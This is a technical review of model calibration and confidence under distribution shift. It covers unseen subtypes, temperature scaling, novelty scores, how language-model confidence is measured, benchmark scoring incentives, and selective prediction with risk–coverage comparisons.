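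Across the 25 categories, those with fewer seen subtypes tended to be more overconfident on unseen ones (a rank correlation of −0.82). Accuracy on seen subtypes did not predict overconfidence once the researchers accounted for the number of subtypes, so a developer can't find the weak categories from low scores on ordinary test images. Counting subtypes helps more. Overconfidence averaged 10.2 points in the half of the categories with more seen subtypes, compared with 21.6 across all of them. But a developer can't reliably use the count to predict which individual category will fail.

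A category with more subtypes often has more training images too, so Su and colleagues ran a separate experiment with a fixed number of images per category. ECE rose by 30.6 points from seen to unseen subtypes when they used one subtype, and by 22.6 points when they used four. More variety therefore reduces the loss of calibration even without extra images, at least over this small range.

The extra variety seems to have lowered ECE by raising accuracy, without making the network more cautious. On unseen subtypes, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 45.8% and ECE fell from 32.5 to 25.8 points. If ECE again equals confidence minus accuracy, mean confidence rose from about 59% to 72%.

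### Recalibration and novelty scores

Temperature scaling fitted on seen subtypes only partly corrects calibration on unseen ones, even though the task and the list of answers stay the same. For ResNet-50, it cut ECE on unseen subtypes from 21.7 to 17.8 points on ImageNet-25 and from 19.3 to 8.3 on iNaturalist. After the correction, ECE on seen subtypes was 1.4 points on both datasets.

Recalibration helped most on iNaturalist because the network there was already overconfident by about 10 points on seen species. Fitting a temperature to those species removed that overconfidence and also lowered confidence on unseen species. On ImageNet-25, the network was nearly calibrated on seen subtypes, so the fitted temperature was only 1.2 and barely changed its confidence. Temperature scaling reduced the seen–unseen difference in ECE for every network on the four larger datasets, but the remaining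 difference was always at least 3.3 points.

Vector scaling, which gives each category's logit its own multiplier and constant, did worse than temperature scaling on three of the four datasets for ResNet-50. On Living-17, its ECE on unseen subtypes was 25.3 points, compared with 19.6 for temperature scaling. Su and colleagues suspect that the more flexible correction fitted the seen subtypes too closely.

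They also fitted a temperature directly to the unseen subtypes, using labels that a developer would not have. This temperature was between about 2 and 3 and reduced ECE on those subtypes to between 2 and 5 points. But it made the network underconfident on seen subtypes, raising ECE on them to about 10 points. To use both temperatures, a system would first have to identify which images show unseen subtypes.

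Su and colleagues tested three scores that might do this. The first was the network's confidence. The second, the energy score, is calculated directly from the logits, so it keeps information about their overall size. The third, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the network's internal features for an image lie from the centre of the nearest category, allowing for how widely features normally spread in each direction.

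Here AUROC measures how often a score ranks an unseen-subtype image as more novel than a seen-subtype one. For ResNet-50, confidence reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.74 on ImageNet-25 and the BREEDS tasks, but only 0.56 on iNaturalist. The energy score did about the same. On the three larger-gap datasets, a confidence cutoff that flagged 50 of 1,000 seen-subtype images would flag only 120 to 160 of 1,000 unseen-subtype images and miss the other 840 to 880.

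The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.45 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Su and colleagues think that training on broad labels alone pulls all the subtypes of a category together in the network's features. If poodles and terriers are both labeled "dog", nothing in training requires the network to preserve the difference between them, and it may then place a Dalmatian among them too. That would help when the network puts the new subtype in the right category, but when the category is wrong, it would hide the fact that the subtype is new.

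### What changes when a network starts from pretraining

Engineers often start from a pretrained network, but Su and colleagues got their main results from networks with random starting weights. In a separate test on ImageNet-25, they took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes, froze its weights and trained only a final part to name the broad categories.

Accuracy on unseen subtypes fell by a similar amount, 28.0 points instead of 30.3, but confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2. ECE rose by 12.8 points instead of 19.2. The Mahalanobis distance also became useful for detecting unseen subtypes, with its AUROC rising from 0.45 to 0.75. Learning to separate 1,000 narrow classes may have preserved distinctions that training on 25 broad labels discards.

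Pretraining also nearly removed the difference between how confidence responded to new content and to damaged images. In the network trained from scratch, confidence fell by 0.37 points for each point of accuracy lost to new subtypes, and by 0.76 for each point lost to corruption. With pretraining, the figures were 0.52 and 0.56. The matched comparison implies about 0.6 for corruption without pretraining, so Su and colleagues evidently calculated the 0.76 differently. The finding that confidence responds more to damage than to unfamiliar content therefore applies mainly to networks trained from scratch. The pretrained network was still overconfident on new subtypes.

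In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied eight tasks, including Living-17 and another BREEDS task, Entity-30. Networks fine-tuned from foundation models (large models pretrained on broad collections of data) were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. After a further test, the researchers attributed the improvement to pretraining rather than model size.

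The training loss also affected calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues combined two methods that discourage extreme probabilities. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct answer from 1 and raises the others from 0. With their setting and 17 categories, the targets are about 0.953 for the correct answer and 0.003 for each of the others. Entropy regularisation adds a reward for spreading probability more evenly. Together, the two methods halved ECE on the shifted versions of Living-17 and Entity-30, compared with ordinary training without later correction.

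On both tasks, however, better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar subtypes. One would expect this if a method lowers confidence on all images, not just unfamiliar ones. Su and colleagues did not test these losses or large foundation models. They studied only image classification, so their results don't establish how language models or models for tabular data would respond to new subtypes.

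### Inputs with missing evidence

An input can also look normal but lack the information needed to answer. For example, a few frames from a video may be sharp but miss the moment a question is about. In concept shift, the correct answer can change while the input stays the same, so nothing in the input's appearance would lower the model's confidence.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tests how Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that accepts images and text, handles missing evidence. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and stated its confidence in each answer, first with 15 to 18 frames per video and then with only six for the same questions.

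Removing about two-thirds of the frames, which left six, barely changed the model's accuracy or its stated confidence. The error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%, while mean confidence fell from 0.832 to 0.804 and median confidence stayed at 0.9. Among answers with at least 0.9 confidence, 9.0% were wrong with all the frames and 8.8% with six. Ortiz concludes from the small change in confidence that it does not track the available evidence. But frames from a short video often repeat one another, as Ortiz acknowledges, so six may have been enough for most questions.

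A better response to losing frames might be a drop in confidence when the answer becomes wrong, as in one example where the model had to say how a brown dog keeps a white dog down. With 18 frames, it chose the right answer, "hold the dog with its paws", at a confidence of 1.00. With six, it chose a wrong answer at 0.70. Ortiz presents this as overconfidence, but the cutoff of 0.71 used elsewhere in the study would have rejected the answer.

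Ortiz also calculated confidence from the model's probabilities for the five options, and this measure moved even less. With six frames from across the video, it rose from 0.870 to 0.876. With six frames from the first half only, its mean fell by just one point, while accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%. This is the pattern Su and colleagues found, on a much smaller scale. But with 300 questions, a five-point change in accuracy could be partly due to chance. Stated confidence roughly tracked accuracy when the model saw only the first half, falling by 2.6 points as accuracy fell by 2.1.

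The results suggest that silent failures might occur on descriptive questions, such as where something is. With the 0.71 cutoff, the system accepted 81 answers to 100 of these questions whether it had all the frames or only six. The number of wrong answers among those it accepted rose from about 6 with all the frames to about 11 with six frames, so it let through more errors without sending any more descriptive questions for review. A difference this small needs a larger test. On questions about causes and the order of events, the system accepted fewer answers at the same cutoff when it had only six frames, and the answers it accepted were more often right.

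## Are language models overconfident when a task is unfamiliar?

Language models are often overconfident on difficult or unusual questions, though in some early tests they were underconfident on unfamiliar tasks. The size of the error depends partly on how developers trained the model. Whether a model appears overconfident also depends partly on how researchers measure confidence. When Ortiz removed frames from the test videos, for example, Gemini's stated confidence fell slightly while the confidence calculated from its probabilities rose.

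### Three ways to measure confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. For a longer answer, they often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that the answer does not score low just for being long. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.405 and a geometric mean of 0.74.

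Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this number like any other text, so it may not match the token probabilities.

The third measure is agreement among repeated answers. Researchers ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the final answers match. If 70 of 100 further answers match the first, the first answer's confidence is 0.70.

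Token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers can disagree as measures of a model's confidence. Token probabilities depend on wording as well as content. In an example from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a model might divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Both count as the same answer when measuring agreement, but agreement can be high for a wrong answer if the model makes the same mistake every time.

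*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compares the three measures on nine reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. All nine answered two sets of maths problems, and six also answered three sets of factual questions. The last column gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

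| Measure of confidence | ECE, maths | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.147 | 0.445 | 0.622 |
| Stated percentage | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.635 |
| Agreement over 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.836 |

Agreement did best in every column, but it requires about 100 times as much computation. The final answer's token probabilities did worst, possibly because the model's reasoning has already determined the answer by that point. A second attempt might reach a different answer and give it an equally high probability.

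### What counts as unfamiliar

Researchers who test an image classifier usually know its training set and can choose test images from outside it. But developers train language models on vast collections of text that they mostly do not disclose, so an outsider can't tell whether a test question, or a close copy of it, was included.

Researchers substitute for a known shift by testing models on harder questions, changing the language or subject, or removing information that the model needs. These substitutes are all imperfect, because a hard question may be famous and appear often in the training text, and that text may include a great deal of writing in a language that the researchers treat as new.

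The tests also cover only some models. Zollo's group used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) studied models not yet trained to act as assistants. The newest model tested in *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) was GPT-5, from 2025. These studies don't show how the largest models of late 2026 behave, and none tested how well an agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, predicts its own success.

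### Predicting whether a model knows the answer

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice question when shown lettered options. Calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the models chose too rarely.

The researchers also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before trying to answer it. For each trivia question, the researchers sampled 30 answers and counted how many were right. If 20 were right, the model learned to predict a probability of about 0.67. The models' predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions.

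On other tasks, the predictions still helped separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing short programs, 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on completing a story. But calibration was often poor, and Kadavath and colleagues found mostly underconfidence. On story completion, the model predicted a low chance of success for almost every question.

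Adding arithmetic, programming and story completion to the training data improved a model's predictions of whether it could answer word problems, which were still new to it, raising the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752. The predictions also went from mostly underconfident to overconfident, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't determine the direction of the error. However, they came from an extra output that the researchers had trained to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly. A model can underestimate that chance and still be overconfident in the answer it gives.

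### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards some outputs over others. The report's plots, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

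Kalai's group offers a reason why base models tend to be calibrated. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down slightly would reduce its cross-entropy loss. A large model can easily learn such a simple correction, so little of this error should remain after training.

The same loss can make image classifiers overconfident once they classify their training examples correctly. Base language models probably differ because they cannot predict most of their training text with certainty, so the loss continues to penalize overconfidence. A language model fine-tuned on a small set of questions can behave more like the classifiers. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on science questions. The model's calibration error reached a minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved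 only marginally.

The type of post-training also affects calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one also trained to imitate example answers, and one trained further with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The loss used in imitation training is lowest on average when the model's probabilities are the true ones. DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and its loss lacks this property. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

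A model's probabilities can remain informative after post-training, even when they are miscalibrated. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback and found it badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature setting of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

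The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. Earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines whether the models are miscalibrated in general or only in chat. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from a user.

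The pattern in GPT-4 has exceptions. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about pictures and found that after fine-tuning, their calibration had improved on more datasets than it had worsened. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 itself was well calibrated on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

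### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are usually scored encourages models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.05 points on average and abstaining scores nothing. This incentive applies to every question, but it causes the most errors on unfamiliar ones, where most guesses are wrong.

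The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right would then expect

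$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points by this formula, although the paper lists the penalty as 2. A model that is 90% likely to be right expects 0.6 points from answering, and one that is 30% likely to be right expects to lose 1.8.

For any confidence target, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds the target. Testers could vary the target and check whether a model abstains when it should, without asking it to state its confidence as a percentage.

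This argument concerns whether a model answers, not how confident it claims to be. A model could guess on every question and still state 5% confidence when it had a 5% chance of being right. The evidence from Kalai and colleagues is also about incentives, and they did not train models under different scoring rules and compare the results.

### Carrying a correction to new languages and subjects

Measuring agreement among 100 answers takes a lot of compute, so Zollo and colleagues developed a way to predict it from a single answer. They collect questions without known answers, have the model answer each one twice, and record whether the two answers match. They then adjust the model's confidence to the observed rate of agreement. For example, if the two answers match on 70 of 100 questions where the token probability is about 0.9, later answers with that probability get a confidence of 0.70.

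One version of the method starts from token probabilities. The other first trains a small predictor on the model's internal features, the numbers it computes while processing the question and answer. The mathematics guarantees, given enough questions, that the adjusted confidence will match the rate of agreement. It doesn't guarantee a match with accuracy. If *C* is the adjusted confidence, *S* the answer's true rate of agreement and *Z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

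$$\bigl|E[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \;\le\; \bigl|E[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|E[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|$$

More unlabelled questions can shrink the first term on the right but not the second, which measures how far agreement differs from correctness. The second term is large when a model gives the same wrong answer repeatedly.

The guarantee also requires the later questions to come from the same source. To test what happens when they don't, Zollo and colleagues took maths problems in eight languages, fitted the correction on one group of languages and tested it on another. They did the same between two sets of maths problems and among three sets of factual questions. The table gives ECE for the maths and factual tasks.

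| Measure of confidence | Maths, same set | Maths, new set | Factual, same set | Factual, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Corrected token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Trained predictor, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |

The uncorrected figures barely change because they don't depend on the fitting data. This experiment therefore tests whether a correction transfers, not whether the model becomes more overconfident on new material. On maths, correcting the token probabilities made them worse than leaving them uncorrected, and the trained predictor was only slightly better than the uncorrected probabilities. On factual questions, the predictor almost halved their error. Across languages, it cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.135 to 0.076.

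Across the 36 combinations of model and question set, the calibration error of token probabilities and stated percentages rose substantially as accuracy fell. A model that always states 95% confidence looks well calibrated on a test where it gets 95% right, but very overconfident on one where it gets 50% right.

### Errors that cancel in the average

A low expected calibration error (ECE) on a mixed test can hide large errors on particular kinds of question. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 70%, but is right on 85% of history questions and 55% of law questions. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero. If a law firm then uses the model, and 80% of the questions are about law and the rest about history, accuracy falls to 61%. The model is now overconfident by nine points, although its confidence and its accuracy on each subject have not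 changed.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar developed a method to find such groups without knowing the subjects in advance. For each question, they subtract the model's confidence from the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A single difference is little evidence of overconfidence, because at a confidence of 0.70 it is always either +0.30 or −0.70. They therefore train a small network to place questions close together when their differences tend to have the same sign, then average the differences over neighbouring questions. A negative average means the model is overconfident on those questions.

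A flexible network could find patterns that are due to chance, so the training procedure penalises very small neighbourhoods, and the researchers measured the final errors on questions they had not used to find the groups. In one of the tests on artificial data with known errors, the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values.

They then applied it to 12 base models and four datasets, covering medical questions, two collections of academic questions, and predictions of which of two responses a person preferred. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset combinations, calibration error was at least 0.06 higher in the worst group than overall. These groups contained 41% of the test examples on average.

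In several model families, calibration varied more between groups as the models got larger. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve faster in some fields than in others.

Temperature scaling with a single temperature cannot correct a model that is overconfident in one subject and underconfident in another. If a hypothetical model is overconfident about law and underconfident about history, lowering its confidence would help with law but make it more underconfident about history. In the experiments, temperature scaling improved overall calibration but often worsened it on examples where the model was already well calibrated. Adjusting confidence separately for each neighbourhood of similar examples avoided this problem. But this adjustment needs examples with known answers, so it has little relevant data when a new kind of question resembles none of them.

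### Medical questions with the right answer removed

Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and the models stated a confidence with each answer. In a second test, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that option as correct. The table gives percentages.

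| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Mean confidence, original | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean confidence after removal | Wrong with high confidence after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8 | 80.9 | 19.2 | 69.1 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 90.9 | 38.2 | 86.3 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6 | 90.1 | 36.8 | 87.1 | 42.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0 | 90.8 | 15.6 | 97.0 | 82.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8 | 98.7 | 23.8 | 99.8 | 76.0 |

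On the original questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident and had an expected calibration error of only 0.040. The other models were overconfident, and Mistral-7B was almost certain of its answers but got half of them wrong.

Good calibration on ordinary questions did not carry over to the altered ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell by about 64 points, but its confidence fell by only 12. It also chose the "insufficient information" option half as often as GPT-4o. Its confidence was still more useful than GPT-4o's for catching errors. Only 23% of GPT-5's wrong answers met the researchers' high-confidence threshold of 0.8, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. A clinic that sent every answer below 0.8 to a doctor would have caught about three-quarters of GPT-5's errors and less than a third of GPT-4o's.

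The two small open models became more confident after the right answer was removed. LLaMA-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 97%, while the probability it assigned to its chosen option averaged 28%. The most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%, so the model's probabilities were spread almost evenly across the options. GPT-4o's two measures were close, at 86.3% and 88.3%.

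The altered questions are a doubtful test of how models handle missing clinical information, because they kept every symptom and test result. A doctor who knew the diagnosis would want to answer "none of these", not "insufficient information". This mismatch may partly explain the low rates of abstention, as may models' reluctance to reject a whole list of options, which Kadavath's group saw in 2022. A better test would remove the facts that a diagnosis depends on.

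Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence hardly changed, which they interpret as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But the warnings removed no information from the questions, and accuracy also stayed about the same. A model that was already well calibrated on the original questions, as GPT-5 nearly was, would therefore have been right to keep its confidence unchanged.

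### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can reward a model for accurate confidence as well as for right answers. Zollo's group cites several methods of this kind. One simple approach is to penalise the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the result, 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

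which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A model that is right 60% of the time would have an average penalty of 0.24 if it stated 60%, and 0.36 if it stated 95%. A reward for right answers alone would be the same in both cases.

Xie and colleagues found that models were better calibrated early in fine-tuning, and they try to preserve that calibration. They save a copy of the model from that stage and penalise later versions for departing too far from the copy's probabilities and the structure of its internal features. They report better calibration than with earlier methods on both image classification and multiple-choice questions.

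Both approaches adjust confidence on the training questions, so neither directly determines confidence on unfamiliar ones. Kadavath's group had also trained models with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, but the models' predictions of their own success were still often poorly calibrated on new tasks.

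## Can a model's own scores pick out its wrong predictions under shift?

A badly calibrated confidence score can still help catch errors, as long as wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. Under distribution shift, a classifier's ordinary confidence usually still ranks its answers better than chance, and few specialised scores have beaten it in large comparisons. But the ranking often gets worse, and a cutoff chosen on data from before the shift lets more errors through.

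### Answering only above a cutoff

In selective prediction, a system gives the model's answer when a score reaches a chosen cutoff, and otherwise abstains or hands the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. For *N* cases with scores $s_i$ and a cutoff *τ*, let $e_i$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

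$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The risk–coverage curve shows the risk at every level of coverage. Suppose a classifier gives five answers which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The risk is 0% at coverages of 20% and 40%, then 33% at 60%, 25% at 80% and 40% at 100%. The average of these five risks, 0.197, is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). A lower AURC is better.

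A perfect ranking would put both wrong answers last and have an AURC of 0.13. The remaining 0.067 comes from ranking the answers badly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses the same comparison for whole classifiers. If a model's accuracy is *a*, a perfect ranking gives no errors until coverage exceeds *a*. At any higher coverage *c*, the accepted answers have an accuracy of *a*/*c*. Real classifiers fall short of this even on ordinary data, partly because some inputs are ambiguous and no score could separate the right answers to them from the wrong ones.

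### The same cutoff after a shift

The following invented figures show 1,000 cases before a shift and 1,000 after it, with the same cutoff.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the system answers | 800 (40 wrong) | 800 (160 wrong) |
| Cases it sends to a reviewer | 200 (60 wrong) | 200 (100 wrong) |
| Coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Selective risk | 5% | 20% |

The reviewer's workload stays the same, so it gives no sign that the risk has quadrupled. Two things have changed. The model makes more errors overall, and abstaining catches a smaller share of them. If *e* is the overall error rate, *d* the share of errors that go to the reviewer and *c* the coverage, then

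$$\text{risk} = \frac{e\,(1-d)}{c}$$

Before the shift, the model's error rate is 10% and abstaining catches 60% of the errors, which gives a risk of 5%. After the shift, the error rate is 26%. If abstaining still caught 60% of the errors, the risk would be 13%, so a fixed cutoff can become unsafe even if the score works as well as before. In this case abstaining catches only 38% of the errors, which raises the risk to 20%.

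Removing frames may have had a similar effect on the descriptive questions in Ortiz's video test. Jaeger and colleagues tested a cutoff on a larger scale with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. They chose cutoffs with a statistical procedure meant to keep the risk below 15%. The risk stayed below that limit on ordinary test images but began to exceed it when they corrupted the images.

### What the main scores measure

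The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, its maximum softmax probability. It falls when another answer's logit comes close to the top one, so it is suited to catching errors where two answers were nearly tied. But it reduces everything the network has computed about an image to one number. Shin and Kim show that in a Vision Transformer whose last layer receives 768 features, small changes to a given image's features affect the confidence in only one direction and leave it almost the same in the other 767. An image can therefore have very unusual features but ordinary confidence.

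The energy score uses the overall size of the logits. In the form where higher means more familiar, it is

$$\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k)$$

Adding 3 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score by 3. This sensitivity to logit size helps detect unfamiliar images if they produce smaller logits, but it can hurt when the aim is to catch errors. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" give a confidence of 0.844 and an energy score of 4.17. Logits of 7, 6.9 and 1 give a confidence of only 0.52, because "cat" and "dog" are almost tied, but an energy score of 7.65. A cutoff between the two energy scores would accept the near-tie and reject the clearer answer.

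The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features *h* lie from the average features $\mu_k$ of the nearest category:

$$d(x) = \min_k \sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k)}$$

The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely features spread in each direction. If the standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, an image two units from the centre has a distance of 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. This score can respond to unusual features that don't affect the softmax output. It fails when an image lies close to the centre of the wrong category, and in Su and colleagues' main tests it detected unseen subtypes no better than chance.

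Ensemble disagreement compares the predictions of several separately trained networks. Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05. Their average is 0.5, the same as if both had given 0.5. To distinguish these cases, researchers measure uncertainty as entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, and subtract the networks' average entropy from the entropy of their averaged prediction. The result is 0.49 for the two networks that disagree and 0 for the two that agree. Disagreement can mean that the training data did not determine the answer. But if all the networks have learned the same misleading pattern, they make the same mistake and the score stays low.

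### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Researchers designed many of these scores to find unfamiliar inputs, which is a different task from finding wrong answers. A classifier can correctly label an ape whose species was missing from its training data and misclassify an ordinary photograph of a familiar bear.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and a classifier gets 120 of those right, along with 760 of the 800 familiar images. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag only those 200. It would catch 80 of the classifier's 120 errors, miss the 40 on familiar images, and send 120 correct predictions for review. Its AUROC would be 1 for finding unfamiliar images but only 0.77 for finding errors.

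The two tasks are nearly the same under new-class shift, because every answer to an unfamiliar image is wrong. Under covariate shift, many answers are still right, so rejecting every unfamiliar image would discard correct ones.

### The 2022 comparison of specialised scores

Jaeger and colleagues argued that four research fields were using incompatible tests for the same practical problem. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, for example, tested whether a score could separate two sources of images, usually without checking which predictions were wrong. Jaeger and colleagues compared the fields' methods in one benchmark, using AURC.

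The benchmark included softmax confidence, the entropy of the softmax probabilities, the largest logit and the Mahalanobis distance. Several scores came from running the network 50 times with dropout, which is similar to using a deep ensemble but takes less compute. ConfidNet adds a component to the network that learns to predict the probability of the correct answer. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an option to abstain, and a method by DeVries and Taylor also learns a separate confidence output.

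The researchers tested these scores on six image collections, using small convolutional networks and a pretrained Vision Transformer (ViT). The shifts included new subtypes, new cameras and hospitals, 15 kinds of corruption at five intensities, and new classes. The table gives some of the ViT's results as wrong answers per 1,000 accepted, averaged over all coverage levels. The last two rows are new-class shifts.

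| Test images | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, from new cameras | 71 | 88 | 170 |
| Unseen subtypes (BREEDS) | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| Tissue samples, from another hospital | 63 | 61 | 95 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs | 69 | 79 | 83 |
| House numbers with unseen digits | 147 | 146 | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, given to a house-number classifier | 53 | 51 | 49 |

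Softmax confidence, with or without dropout, was best or close to best on all the ordinary test sets and under every shift except new classes. The Mahalanobis distance, which was designed to detect new classes, did better on them but clearly worse on most other shifts. ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers' hold-back score and the DeVries and Taylor method did not generalize well to the harder datasets and shifts.

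AURC also counts the errors that a method causes or prevents, which affected some of these rankings. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, ConfidNet ranked answers better than averaging over dropout runs, but dropout had 67 wrong answers per 1,000 accepted, compared with 73 for ConfidNet, because it made the classifier more accurate. On tissue samples from another hospital, however, the ViT trained for dropout was only 61% accurate, compared with 83% for the plain ViT, so it had 304 wrong answers per 1,000 accepted instead of 63.

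Softmax confidence did better than the alternatives but was still not good enough. For the ViT, the figure on BREEDS rose from 2 per 1,000 on familiar subtypes to 105 per 1,000 on unseen ones. For the convolutional networks, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.78 on BREEDS and from 0.89 to 0.71 on the tissue samples. The AUROC stayed at about 0.90 on the wildlife photographs, so a shift does not always damage the ranking.

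The study also found that a rounding error had made softmax confidence perform worse in earlier work. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, a confidence very close to 1 is rounded to exactly 1. At the standard 32-bit precision, this happened to 82% of the ViT's predictions on CIFAR-10, so they could not be ranked against each other. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. A proposed method could therefore have seemed better than softmax confidence just because its scores were not rounded.

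### Newer benchmarks on shifted photographs

Shin and Kim repeated the comparison in 2026 with 19 existing scores and newer image models. They tested each model on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet: 75 sets of corrupted photographs, the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The table shows the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. CANARY is their own method.

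| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Largest logit | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.785 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Energy and the Mahalanobis distance were worse than softmax confidence at picking out wrong predictions on all three models. The Mahalanobis distance gave good results on ConvNeXt but ranked the ViT's answers worse than chance, so an engineer who chose it from the ConvNeXt results would have been misled.

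CANARY removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. The remaining directions have little effect on softmax confidence. In these directions, it measures how far the new image lies from training images of the predicted category. It then combines this distance with the confidence, using a weight fitted on ordinary images.

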